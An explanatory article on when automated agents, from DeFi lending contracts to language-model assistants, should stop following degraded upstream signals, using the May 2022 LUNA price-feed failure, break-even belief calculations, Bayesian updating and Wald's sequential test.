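# When an automated agent should stop following an external signal that has degraded

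## Agents, upstream signals and silent decay

Many computer programs act on information from sources they do not control. A lending program values collateral with a price feed, a shop's ordering program follows a demand forecast, and a language-model assistant relies on a search tool or another model's answers. Any of these sources can get worse without producing an error, and the program then keeps acting on bad information, as designed. Trading firms have failed because a program kept running after it should have stopped, and language models reached through a provider have lost quality while their names stayed the same. Designers therefore have to decide when a program should stop following a source, what it should do in the meantime, and when it may start following the source again.

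### The LUNA price feed, May 2022

LUNA was the native cryptocurrency of the Terra blockchain, whose developer also issued TerraUSD, a coin designed to stay at one dollar (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, *Anatomy of a Run*). Holders of TerraUSD could exchange it for newly created LUNA, and they did so on a huge scale when TerraUSD fell below a dollar in May 2022. According to DefiLlama's *LUNA Collapse in May 2022*, the supply of LUNA grew from 1.5 billion to 163 billion coins between 11 and 12 May. LUNA's price had already dropped from over $80 to $0.69 in five days, and it kept falling.

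Venus Protocol is a lending service that runs as a program on a blockchain. Users deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another against it, and no employee approves the loan. To value the collateral, Venus used Chainlink price feeds, which publish the median of reports from a network of nodes. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* gives the LUNA feed's built-in minimum as $0.10. According to the contract code in Ackee's *Chainlink Data Feeds*, the contract rejects any update whose median falls outside a set minimum and maximum. The last accepted price, which for LUNA was $0.107, then stays in place, and any program that asks for the price still receives it in the normal format.

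Venus Protocol said the feed was suspended at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May. Its LUNA market stayed open while the real price dropped to about $0.01. The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) quotes a first statement in which Venus counted 230 million LUNA deposited from two accounts. The program valued these coins at over $24 million and lent about $13.5 million against them, though they were worth only about $2.3 million at the market price. A borrower could buy a coin for about one cent, borrow nearly six cents against it, and never repay the loan.

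The team noticed the gap four hours after the feed stopped and paused the entire protocol after almost six, at about 15:15 UTC. Venus Protocol later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million. Blizz Finance, a smaller lender, lost $8.3 million and closed. Its team blamed a timelock, a compulsory delay between an administrator's command and its execution. *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco* (crypto.news, 2022) quotes the team as saying that attackers drained the protocol "before we could pause".

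Venus called the suspension unanticipated. Chainlink replied in a statement carried by The Record that an automatic circuit breaker had fired to protect users against flash crashes and manipulation, that some users had paused their applications in time, and that its documentation recommended doing so. DefiLlama adds that the oldest archived version of that documentation, from November 2021, did not include the recommended steps. Venus and Chainlink can both be right about the facts. The circuit breaker was a safety device at the source, but it caused a fault in the programs downstream because Chainlink's warnings went to people and the contracts kept reading a normal-looking number.

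The missing check takes a line or two of code. Every accepted update carries a timestamp, so a program can calculate a price's age and reject it if it is too old. Ackee found that many protocols test only whether the price is greater than zero, and $0.107 passes that test. Chainlink now advises developers to track the timestamp and to pause or switch to another mode of operation when an answer arrives late. Chainlink also no longer uses the minimum and maximum values on most feeds.

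Setting the age limit is harder than writing the check. A Chainlink feed publishes a new price when the value has moved by a set amount or when a fixed interval, called the heartbeat, has passed. Some heartbeats last several hours, so a gap between updates is normal within that interval and usually means that the price has barely moved. An age limit shorter than the heartbeat rejects good prices. A much longer one would have let LUNA fall for hours before the check rejected the old price. Comparison with a second price source would probably have caught the problem sooner, but Venus had only one. Venus Protocol's *Resilient Price Oracle* later described this dependence on one source as "a single point of failure".

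### Definitions

The Venus contract was a *delegated agent*, a program that acts on someone's behalf without approval of each action. The term covers very simple programs like this one, which had no model and no judgement, as well as a language model that books travel. The LUNA price was an *upstream signal*, information that an agent acts on but whose source it does not control. *Silent degradation* is a drop in a signal's quality that produces no error message and leaves the signal's format normal.

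A *fallback* is what the agent does instead of using the signal, such as following a simpler rule, consulting another source, using its own knowledge or taking no action. A *stopping rule* is set in advance and defines what evidence will make the agent stop following the signal. On 12 May, Venus had a way to pause but no rule for when to use it, so people who happened to look initiated the pause.

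None of this requires any change in the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a permission system on that observation. A trading agent may have approval to trade alone because someone tested it under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. If a market disruption breaks those assumptions, the system should restrict the agent to smaller positions, trades that a human must approve, or recommendations only, even though its model, strategy and credentials have not changed. Shajari tested the scheme in simulated trading scenarios, which show that the rules execute as written but not how much harm they would prevent.

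Degradation is "silent" only to the agent. Another component may well have detected the fault, but its message was lost before it reached the agent. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working language-model agent system, describes one such case. A backup model provider had run out of free quota, and its response included the reason. One layer of software wrapped the response in a generic server error, the next never read the contents, and the last reduced it to an error code and a short phrase. In an agent system, such a shortened message often goes to another language model, which may invent an explanation for it.

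A source's own status reports do not help much either. In every case that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) collected, the failing component reported that it was working, and wrong results or an outside audit revealed the failure. This is nearly true by definition, because the cases were selected for being silent. Still, a source's status messages cannot be the only evidence of its quality.

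### Five kinds of decay

A signal can degrade in several ways, and a check that detects one may miss another. The table gives an example of each for a shop that orders stock based on a demand forecast.

| Kind of decay | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The signal stops updating | Monday's forecast arrives again on Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Noisier | Errors grow in both directions | Forecasts that used to miss by 5 items now miss by 20, too high as often as too low |
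| Biased | Errors lean one way | Every forecast comes out about 10% too low |
| Replaced | A different source answers under the same name | The supplier swaps in a model built for another region |
| Accurate but unrelated | The signal still measures the same thing, which no longer predicts the outcome | The forecast still predicts visitor numbers correctly, but visitors now buy elsewhere |

LUNA was a stale signal, but signals can also go stale routinely. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) points out that price feeds for tokenized shares, which are blockchain tokens backed by ordinary stock, can freeze at the last traded price whenever the exchange closes. A frozen feed does not reflect news that arrives overnight.

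Aave, a large lending protocol, provides an example of bias. It capped the exchange rate it would accept for wstETH, a token that represents interest-earning ether. Aave projected the cap from a stored rate and a stored time, which no longer matched because a separate limit allowed the stored rate to rise by only 3% every three days. The resulting cap was below the true market rate. Value the Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* reports that the low price led to forced sales of collateral in 34 accounts. As with LUNA's floor price, the error came from a limit on what the feed could report.

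The LUNA collapse produced the clearest example of replacement. Terra's developers launched a new coin, also named LUNA, and the old one became Luna Classic. Some of the network's validators, the operators who supplied prices to a protocol called Mirror, had not updated their software. The Record's *Mirror Protocol suffers $2 million exploit after $90 million stolen in October* (2022) reports that Mirror then valued the old coin, worth about $0.0001, at the new coin's price of about $9.80. CertiK's *Mirror Protocol Exploited Due to Incorrect Oracle Price* examines one transaction in which collateral worth $10 secured a loan of around $300,000. The price was recent, so it would have passed a timestamp check. Replacement is often deliberate and useful. Chainlink has programs read a fixed address so that it can replace the contract behind that address without interrupting them, which means an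 unchanged name is weak evidence that the source is the same.

The most awkward case is a signal that is still accurate but has lost its connection to the outcome. Venus Protocol prices some staked tokens from the exchange rate in the issuer's own contract, assuming that the token can be redeemed at that rate. It acknowledges that this pricing may become unreliable if redemption fails. The price would still match the contract, but it would no longer indicate what a lender could get by selling the token.

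Some lenders fix a coin's price at its promised value. In March 2026 an attacker created about 80 million unbacked units of USR, a coin meant to be worth one dollar. The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026) reports that USR fell to $0.025 within 17 minutes, while some lending vaults still valued it at a hardcoded $1.

Li and Xu (2026), in *When the Peg Breaks*, studied three years of such events and found 15 in which lending markets kept pricing a coin above its market price. Losses totaled $686.8 million, about two thirds of which fell on lenders who had never held the coin. Let *p* be the market price, *p̂* the price the lender uses, *λ* the fraction of that price it will lend, and *κ* the transaction cost. A borrower who buys the coin, pledges it and never repays gains *λp̂ − p − κ* per coin, and so makes a profit once the market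 price drops below *λp̂ − κ*. Li and Xu apply this to prices fixed on purpose and exclude stale feeds, but the arithmetic is the same for a price frozen by accident.

A lender might fix a price on purpose because following the market means selling borrowers' collateral on every dip, including dips that reverse. In March 2023 the dollar coin USDC fell to about $0.88 and later recovered. Aave's feed tracked the fall correctly, and borrowers lost collateral at the depressed price. Li and Xu write that "each oracle rule protects one party and exposes the other". Anyone who designs a stopping rule faces a similar choice, because ignoring a sound signal also harms people.

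The kinds of degradation overlap, since a stale price in a falling market is also biased upwards. The distinction matters mostly for detection. An agent can detect staleness by checking a timestamp, and noise or bias by comparing the signal with a second source that does not share the fault. If the signal no longer tracks the outcome, the agent can detect this only by comparing it with the outcome itself, which for a lender is the price at which collateral actually sells.

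### Speed and duration

The LUNA feed went from useful to harmful within hours, and a single comparison with the market would have shown it. When a signal decays gradually, there is no point at which one comparison reveals the problem. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* models a visible error as the sum of many deviations, each too small to trigger any guard. This suggests that a monitor should add up evidence over time instead of testing each observation alone.

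*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) simulates the problem with 200 calls to a user-profile service that returns increasingly incomplete answers over four stages. By the second stage, 22% of the answers were incomplete, but the accuracy of downstream decisions had changed by only 0.01, to 0.86. It changed by 0.03 over all four stages. A monitor that counted incomplete answers raised a warning at the second stage, when the change in accuracy would have looked like ordinary variation. The designers chose these numbers, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Also, if decisions remain nearly as good, an agent may gain very little by abandoning the service.

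The right response also depends on how long the fault will last. On 4 September 2026 the lending protocol Vesu briefly received wrong prices from a feed named Pragma. Before the fault passed, the protocol had liquidated 47 borrowing positions, with about $3 million in collateral affected, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026). A temporary fault like this calls for a pause of a few minutes. A forecast built before a competitor opened next door will not recover by itself, so its owner has to rebuild or replace it. The agent usually cannot tell which situation it is in when the alarm first sounds, so there is a good case for a first response that is easy to undo.

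### The parts of a stopping system

A working system needs a measure of quality, a threshold, a response, a human contact and a condition for resuming. After the LUNA losses, Venus promised or built something for each.

The measure is a number that tracks the signal's quality. Venus Protocol proposed two measures: the time since a feed last responded and the gap between its price and another price. The code that calculates the measure also needs checking. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes 67 automatic checks that ran empty code for months and passed every time, because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong field.

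The threshold is the value at which the agent acts. Venus Protocol's later design, *ResilientOracle*, divides a reference price by the reported price and accepts the reported price only if the ratio falls within set bounds. Venus lists bounds of 0.99 and 1.01 for several markets. On 12 May 2022 the ratio for LUNA was about 0.01 / 0.107, or 0.09, which would have failed any sensible bound. Most cases are less clear, and in those a tight threshold produces false alarms while a loose one lets losses build up.

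Venus's program compares its main source with a reference source called the pivot. If they disagree, it compares a fallback source with the pivot, and then the main source with the fallback. If no pair agrees, it returns an error instead of a price. For markets without a second feed, Venus promised to pause only the affected market. The response to a degraded signal also has to cover actions already under way. Shajari gives the example of a trade that an agent was entitled to make when the trade joined a queue, but not when its turn came. The software that executes the trade should reject it and require a new authorization.

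An alert has to reach a human contact who has the knowledge and power to intervene and can act faster than the losses grow. Venus took four hours to notice the problem and about two more to act, through a transaction that needed several people's signatures. Blizz had a human contact, but a timelock prevented that person from acting in time.

The condition for resuming states what must be true before the agent follows the signal again. Venus Protocol's *Venus Luna Incident update 3* sets out a staged return, because prices had moved during the pause and the program would have immediately liquidated many borrowers if Venus had switched everything back on at once. Venus would first set all price feeds to zero, which would block borrowing and liquidation but allow repayment. Borrowers would then have 12 hours to repay before live prices returned for every coin except LUNA and TerraUSD. Live prices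 for those two would return about a day later, once they no longer counted as collateral. A vote to remove both coins was to follow.

### A stock-ordering agent

Almost any check would have caught the problem in the LUNA case, so it is a poor example for studying thresholds. A smaller example with less obvious odds is more useful.

An agent reorders stock for a shop using a demand forecast from an outside supplier. The forecast is right 90% of the time when it is working normally and 60% of the time when it has degraded. The degraded forecast arrives in the same format and at the same hour, without warning. The agent's fallback is a simple rule, such as ordering whatever sold in the same week last year, which is right 75% of the time regardless of the forecast's state. Each wrong order counts as one unit of loss, whether the shop ends up with too much stock or too little. Mistakes are independent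 from one order to the next, and switching between the forecast and the fallback adds no loss.

The expected cost of an order is the chance that it is wrong:

- 0.10 units with the healthy forecast
- 0.25 units with the fallback
- 0.40 units with the degraded forecast

Over 100 orders, an agent that follows the degraded forecast loses on average 15 units more than it would with the fallback, and an agent that abandons a healthy forecast loses on average 15 units more than it would have by following it. These losses are equal only because 75% is halfway between 90% and 60%, and they would rarely be so close in a real shop.

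The choice is hard only because the agent doesn't know whether the forecast has degraded. It sees only the forecasts and, some time later, whether each order was right, and even a healthy forecast leads to one wrong order in ten.

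## When the fallback beats the signal

A degraded forecast may still be the best information available. Suppose the accuracy of the shop's forecast falls from 90% to 80%. The agent now makes twice as many mistakes, but it should keep following the forecast because the fallback, last year's sales, is right only 75% of the time. The agent should stop when the fallback would do better, which it can't determine just by comparing the forecast's current accuracy with its past accuracy.

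### The break-even belief

Let *b* be the probability, given everything the agent has seen, that the forecast has degraded to 60% accuracy. If the agent follows the forecast, its chance of a correct order is

0.90(1 − *b*) + 0.60*b* = 0.90 − 0.30*b*

The fallback, last year's sales, is right with probability 0.75, and the forecast does equally well at *b* = 0.5. The agent should follow the forecast when *b* is below 0.5 and use last year's sales when it is above.

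More generally, let *h* be the signal's accuracy when healthy, *d* its accuracy when degraded and *f* the fallback's accuracy. The break-even belief that the signal has degraded is (*h* − *f*) / (*h* − *d*). It drops to 0.17 if the fallback is right 85% of the time and rises to 0.83 if the fallback is right 65% of the time. A fallback that is right 55% of the time is never the better choice, since even the degraded forecast is more accurate.

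The formula assumes that the fallback works equally well whether or not the forecast has degraded. That assumption fails if one event damages both the forecast and the fallback. For example, a competitor that opens next door makes last year's sales figures misleading as well as the forecast. If the fallback's accuracy drops to 50% whenever the forecast's drops to 60%, the agent should follow the forecast even when it is certain that the forecast has degraded.

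*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) applies the same rule to a language model that can consult six other models or answer alone. The model should consult them only when trust, the probability that good advice is available, exceeds (*f* − *d*) / (*h* − *d*), which is one minus the break-even belief. Here *f* is the model's accuracy on its own, so a stronger model should have a higher threshold for consulting the others.

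Their experiments replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On mathematics, coding and reading questions, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 72.9% alone and 73.2% with advice, even when all the advice was wrong. On a second set, which included commonsense, science and reasoning questions, it scored 66.5% alone, 65.6% when a quarter of the advice was wrong and 50.6% when all of it was. With the rule in place, the model kept consulting the advisers on about 85% of questions in the first set however bad the advice became, but its consultation rate on the second set fell from 90% to 21%.

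People who work with imperfect automation also show a crossover. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) pooled 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration and estimated that an automated aid improves performance once it is right more than about 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 72%. A wide interval is expected, because the cut-off should depend on how well people do unaided, which varies from task to task. An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon, which found a similar figure, included only studies in which people could also see the raw data. Someone who can combine an aid with their own judgement may benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are. The shop's agent can't benefit in this way, because it uses either the forecast or the fallback for each order.

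### Unequal costs

Accuracy is enough to set the threshold only while every mistake costs the same and switching is free. In units of loss, following the forecast costs 0.10 + 0.30*b* per order on average and the fallback costs 0.25. Several changes to the shop would move the break-even point:

- If the fallback takes a clerk's time worth 0.06 units per order, the break-even belief rises to 0.70.
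- If a degraded forecast misses by more, so that each of its mistakes costs two units, it falls to 0.21.
- If switching costs three units once and the agent then uses the fallback for 100 orders, the extra 0.03 units per order raise it to 0.60. Over only 20 orders the extra is 0.15 units, and the agent should not switch even if it is certain. A short fault may cost less than the switch.

Two users of the same signal can therefore be right to stop following it at different points. Weather forecasters know this as the cost/loss rule, under which a user should take protective action once the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* uses the rule to compare forecasting systems. A supplier that sets one alarm threshold for all its customers will set it wrongly for most of them.

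*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent that can pass a task to a person. The agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least one minus the ratio of the cost of escalation to the cost of an error. The shop's fallback is like a reviewer who costs 0.25 units an order, so the forecast has to be right with probability at least 0.75. It stops meeting that standard at *b* = 0.5.

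With more than two options, there is more than one threshold. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives an example from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which an agent must decide what to do about a failed software test. Let *b* now be the probability that the failure comes from a real fault in new code. Dismissing the failure wastes two hours of a developer's time if the fault is real, or 2*b* hours on average. Withdrawing the code wastes one hour if there is no fault, or 1 − *b* hours on average. Asking a person takes a quarter of an hour either way. To lose the least time on average, the agent should dismiss the failure when *b* is below 0.125, withdraw the code when *b* is above 0.75, and ask a person when *b* is in between.

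An error in *b* matters only if a threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. As Vatsa and Eiers point out, an estimate of 0.3 that should have been 0.5 changes nothing, because the agent asks a person in both cases. An estimate of 0.8 that should have been 0.7 makes the agent withdraw code when it should have asked, with an expected loss of three minutes. In the shop, a belief that is off by 0.1 can lose at most 0.03 units per order. A rough estimate of *b* is often good enough if single orders are small.

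### Actions that cannot be undone

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts an agent that opens the wrong file with one that emails the wrong person. The two mistakes may be equally likely, but an agent can close the file, while it cannot recall the email. A fixed limit on the probability of error would treat both mistakes alike. The alternative is to compare the expected results of intervening and continuing, and to intervene when the gain outweighs the drawbacks.

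When one option is irreversible, such a comparison should include the value of being able to decide later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this idea, which Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced in 1974. Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming now, or leave it standing and find out what it is worth. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the value of clearing with the expected value of preservation. But an owner who waits can still clear the forest if it turns out to be worth little, so waiting is worth more than committing to preserve it for ever. Clearing now is justified only if it is worth more than waiting, which is a stricter test.

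The same reasoning applies to a large order in the shop. Suppose that the agent must place a seasonal order which the supplier will not take back, and that a mistake costs 20 units. The agent can also wait a week, at a cost of 0.6 units for late stock, while someone establishes for certain whether the forecast has degraded. The expected costs are:

- 2 + 6*b* if the agent follows the forecast now
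- 5 if it uses the fallback now
- 2.6 + 3*b* if it waits and then uses whichever is better

The agent should now follow the forecast only when *b* is below 0.2, use the fallback only when *b* is above 0.8, and wait in between. At *b* = 0.4, an agent using the ordinary rule would follow the forecast at an expected cost of 4.4 units, compared with 3.8 for waiting. If the shop could cancel the order for free, the agent would have no reason to wait, since it could order now and correct the order after the check. For an everyday order, where a mistake costs one unit, the check could save at most 0.075 units, which is less than the 0.6 units the delay would cost.

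Waiting helps only if it brings information, and it can do lasting harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where neither spending on controls nor warming during a delay can be reversed. The lending program Venus could have lifted a pause on new loans at any time, but it could not recover the money it lent against LUNA, so a modest suspicion about the price justified pausing them. A pause on forced sales is harder to justify on the same evidence, because collateral that really is losing value will keep losing it during the pause. An agent may therefore need a different threshold for each action that depends on the same signal.

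### Updating the belief after each order

The agent can calculate *b* from its record of right and wrong orders. It is easiest to work with odds, *b* / (1 − *b*). A degraded forecast is wrong 40% of the time and a healthy one 10%, so by Bayes' rule each wrong order multiplies the odds of degradation by 0.40 / 0.10 = 4. Each correct order multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.90 = 2/3. An agent that starts at *b* = 5% and then sees nothing but errors moves as follows:

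| Errors in a row | Odds of degradation | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% |

The agent switches to the fallback after the third error. Correct orders count against switching, but it takes between three and four of them to cancel one error.

The starting value of *b* is a guess, but a fivefold difference in it delays the switch by only one order. If *b* starts at 1% instead of 5%, three errors raise it to 39%, and a fourth raises it to 72%.

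The factor of 4 is a bigger worry. It assumes that errors are independent, but a public holiday might spoil three orders in a row from a healthy forecast. The three errors would then be one piece of evidence, and *b* should be nearer 17% than 77%. The factor also depends on how bad the degraded forecast is. If it is right 80% of the time, an error only doubles the odds, and the agent would be wrong to leave the forecast anyway. A threshold on *b* also can't guarantee how often the agent will drop a healthy forecast by mistake, though some sequential tests can.

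### A forecast that can change at any time

These updates assume that the forecast was either healthy or degraded from the start and never changes. Over a long record, that assumption makes the agent slow to detect degradation that begins later. After 100 orders with 10 errors, the number expected from a healthy forecast, the odds against degradation are more than 100 billion to one. If the forecast degraded the next day, the agent would need 19 errors in a row to bring *b* back above 50%.

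The memory that Feng and colleagues built for their model has a related weakness. They prove that its estimates do not depend on the order in which evidence arrives. This is convenient when advisers are stable, but if one deteriorates halfway through, its early successes count as much as its recent failures.

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, use a model in which the hidden state can change at every step. A healthy tool degrades with probability *α*, and a degraded one recovers with probability *β*. Before each new observation, the agent revises its belief to

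*b*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *b*)*α*

and only then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose that in the shop *α* is 0.01 and *β* is 0.02. However many correct orders the agent sees, *b* then never settles below about 1.9%, because the forecast might have degraded since the last one. From that floor three errors in a row take *b* to 67%. The agent responds to a late failure almost as fast as to an early one.

Because the signal has a chance of recovering, *b* drifts towards *α* / (*α* + *β*), which is one third here, if outcomes stop arriving. If an agent stopped at 67%, *b* would fall below 50% again after 24 orders without evidence, and under the break-even rule the agent would return to the forecast even though nobody had checked it. The shop can avoid this because the forecasts keep coming and the agent can score them against sales without acting on them. An agent that stops calling a search tool gets no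 such evidence unless it sends test queries.

Anand and Singh use the belief to choose between two ways of checking work that passes along a chain of language-model agents. A cheap automated test catches a share *c* of the errors a piece of work has inherited, but only *kc* when the tool behind it has degraded. A dearer check catches a share *r* in either state. The agents also introduce new errors, which neither check can catch, with probability *g* when the tool is healthy and *g′* when it has degraded. If *g′* is at least *g*, the best choice switches at most once as *b* rises, from the cheap test to the dearer check, provided that

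(1 − *k*)*c*(1 − *g′*) ≥ (*g′* − *g*)(*r* − *kc*)

Degradation has two opposing effects. It weakens the cheap test, which makes the more expensive check more attractive. The left side measures this effect. Degradation also produces more new errors, on which any check is wasted, and the right side measures how much of the more expensive check's advantage they remove. If new errors are equally common in both states, the right side is zero and the condition always holds. A real switching point then exists if the more expensive check's extra cost is more than it saves at *b* = 0 and less than it saves at *b* = 1.

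The proof assumes that the choice of check affects neither future errors nor the evidence the agent will see, so the agent can treat each decision separately. This assumption fails for an agent that learns about a tool only by using it, which has some reason to keep trying a doubtful tool past the break-even point to learn more about it.

In one example with four options, the cheap test was best up to a *b* of about 0.345, and the most thorough check was best above that. This switching point depends only on costs and catch rates, so it did not change with the quality of the evidence, but better evidence got the agent to it sooner. When the chance that the evidence flagged a degraded tool rose from 30% to 99%, the average number of observations before *b* reached 0.9 fell from about five to one.

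In a simulation of 300,000 steps, a policy that tracked *b* left errors in 13.7% of the work, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mix of checks that used the same resources. The advantage disappeared when the degraded test kept 80% of its normal catch rate, because tracking degradation is worthwhile only if it could change the decision, and the same check was then best in both states.

All of these tests are synthetic simulations of the model's own equations, with costs and catch rates that Anand and Singh chose by hand. They include no data on how real tools degrade. Even inside the model, the single threshold doesn't always hold. Among 500 random cases with four options and more new errors in the degraded state, nine broke the pattern of using the cheap test over one initial range and one fixed choice afterwards.

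### Misleading tools compared with no tools

Using the break-even formula on a real agent requires measuring how well the agent does without the signal. Most tests of faulty tools compare only good results with bad ones. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents without evidence. The agents repeatedly reasoned, called a search tool and read the result, for up to eight steps. Only the text returned by the tool varied, while the prompt, available actions and step limit stayed the same. The tool returned the correct evidence, misleading evidence taken from other pages, or no evidence, in which case the agent had to rely on what it already knew.

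The main tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and FEVER, in which the agent judges whether the evidence supports a claim. A smaller trial replaced the search tool with a calculator that returned wrong results on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). F1 measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. The last column applies the break-even formula to each row, taking *b* as the probability that the tool misleads throughout the task.

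| Task and measure | Model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, F1 | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| FEVER, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 0.23 |
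| FEVER, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 0.45 |

In every row, misleading evidence was worse than none. The break-even values vary far more than the scores with correct evidence, mainly because the models differ in how many questions they can answer unaided. GPT-4o could answer many of the HotpotQA questions without the search tool, so it should have stopped using the tool once there was a 21% chance that the evidence was misleading. Llama-3.1-8B could answer almost none of them unaided, so it would have lost little by relying on the tool until a fault was nearly certain.

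A weak search tool doesn't explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that could return exactly the right pages, the model's score with correct evidence rose to 54.9, while the other two scores hardly moved. GPT-4o's score may have collapsed partly because of wasted effort. With misleading evidence, it used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which suggests it kept searching instead of settling on a false answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway (2026)* likewise finds that agents rarely stop querying a source they have judged useless.

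These models all date from 2024, and the GPT-4o figures come from only 100 questions, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The underlying problem persists, though. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* and found that corrupted tool results often replaced answers the agents got right without any tool.

How long a fault lasts matters as much as how bad it is. In another version of the HotpotQA test, only the first search returned misleading evidence, and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 with no evidence and 44.8 with a working tool. An agent that gave up after the first bad result would have lost most of that gain over having no evidence. When the tool kept returning wrong pages on the right topic, the score was 9.5, so plausible errors did nearly as much harm as irrelevant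 text.

### Rejecting bad evidence

Once an agent recognizes misleading evidence, it has only its fallback to rely on. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple filter that queried the tool twice and passed the result on only if the two answers shared at least half of their combined words. Otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results. With 70% of the evidence corrupted, the filter let no corrupted results through to Qwen2.5-7B, yet the model's score rose by only 5.9 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 2.9 without evidence, the same filter lowered the score by 4.8 points. A prompt warning the models about unreliable tools raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

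Zhang and colleagues conclude that a filter helps only to the extent that the agent can manage without the evidence it removes. Their filter also discarded good evidence whenever the second copy was bad, which may explain part of the result. With 30% of the evidence corrupted, it accepted 527 of 1,043 results (51%), close to the 49% of cases in which two independent answers would both be clean.

Splitting the questions by what Qwen2.5-7B already knew gives better support for their conclusion. On the 73 questions it could answer from memory, the filter raised the success rate by 27.4 points at 70% corruption. On the other 227, the filter lowered the rate by 1.3 points, indistinguishable from no effect. Other ways of splitting the questions gave the same pattern, with clear gains where the model knew the answer and small losses where it didn't. The losses never met the standard of significance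 that Zhang and colleagues had set in advance, and they call the evidence directional. Because the filter's value varies by question, a single break-even belief for a whole task is only an average. An agent that can estimate its own accuracy on each question, as the model in *BaRe-Mem* does, can drop a doubtful source only where it knows the answer.

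## Alarms based on observed errors

The shop's agent soon learns whether each order was right, so it can base an alarm on the errors. Two numbers describe how well such an alarm works. The *average run length* is the expected number of orders before a false alarm if the forecast does not degrade. The *detection delay* is the number of orders between a real change and the alarm. A more sensitive alarm shortens both, so the designer has to trade faster detection against more frequent false alarms.

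### Repeated significance tests

An ordinary significance test is the obvious way to detect degradation, but repeating it makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the shop's owner checks the last 100 orders and treats 16 or more errors as a sign that the forecast has degraded. A healthy forecast has only a 4% chance of causing that many errors in a single review. If the owner reviews every new batch of 100 orders, a healthy forecast has a 33% chance of failing at least one of the first ten reviews.

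Medical researchers had the same problem when they tested a trial's accumulating results several times. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount McPherson's calculation that testing the data ten times raises a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Using a 1.07% significance threshold for each test brings the overall rate back to 5%.

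That correction works only if the number of checks is fixed in advance. An agent that checks after every order has no final check, and *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that the false-positive rate then climbs towards 100% as monitoring goes on. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which deals with online experiments, calls ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions while watching results come in. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested the data after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for continuous checking kept the false-positive rate below 5%.

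Reviewing in batches is also slow. If the forecast degrades partway through a batch, the owner finds out at the end of that batch or the next one, after about 70 orders on average.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that permits a check after every observation. For the shop it works as follows:

1. Assume that the forecast is either healthy throughout, with a 10% error rate, or degraded throughout, with a 40% error rate.
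2. Start a score at zero. After each order, add the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability under a degraded forecast divided by its probability under a healthy one. An error adds ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.386, and a correct order adds ln(0.60/0.90) = −0.405.
3. Declare the forecast degraded if the score reaches an upper limit, and healthy if it reaches a lower one. Otherwise, wait for the next order.

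The scores are the logarithms of the factors 4 and 2/3 that the agent used to update its belief. The limits depend on the risks the user will accept, and Wald's companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), leaves that choice to the investigator. If *α* is the risk of judging a healthy forecast degraded and *β* is the risk of judging a degraded forecast healthy, the upper limit is about ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) and the lower limit is about ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)).

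With both risks at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. Three errors in a row are enough to conclude that the forecast has degraded, and eight correct orders in a row are enough to conclude that it is healthy. The test takes about 9 orders on average if the forecast has degraded and about 12 if it is healthy. A fixed-length test with the same risks needs about 20. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average.

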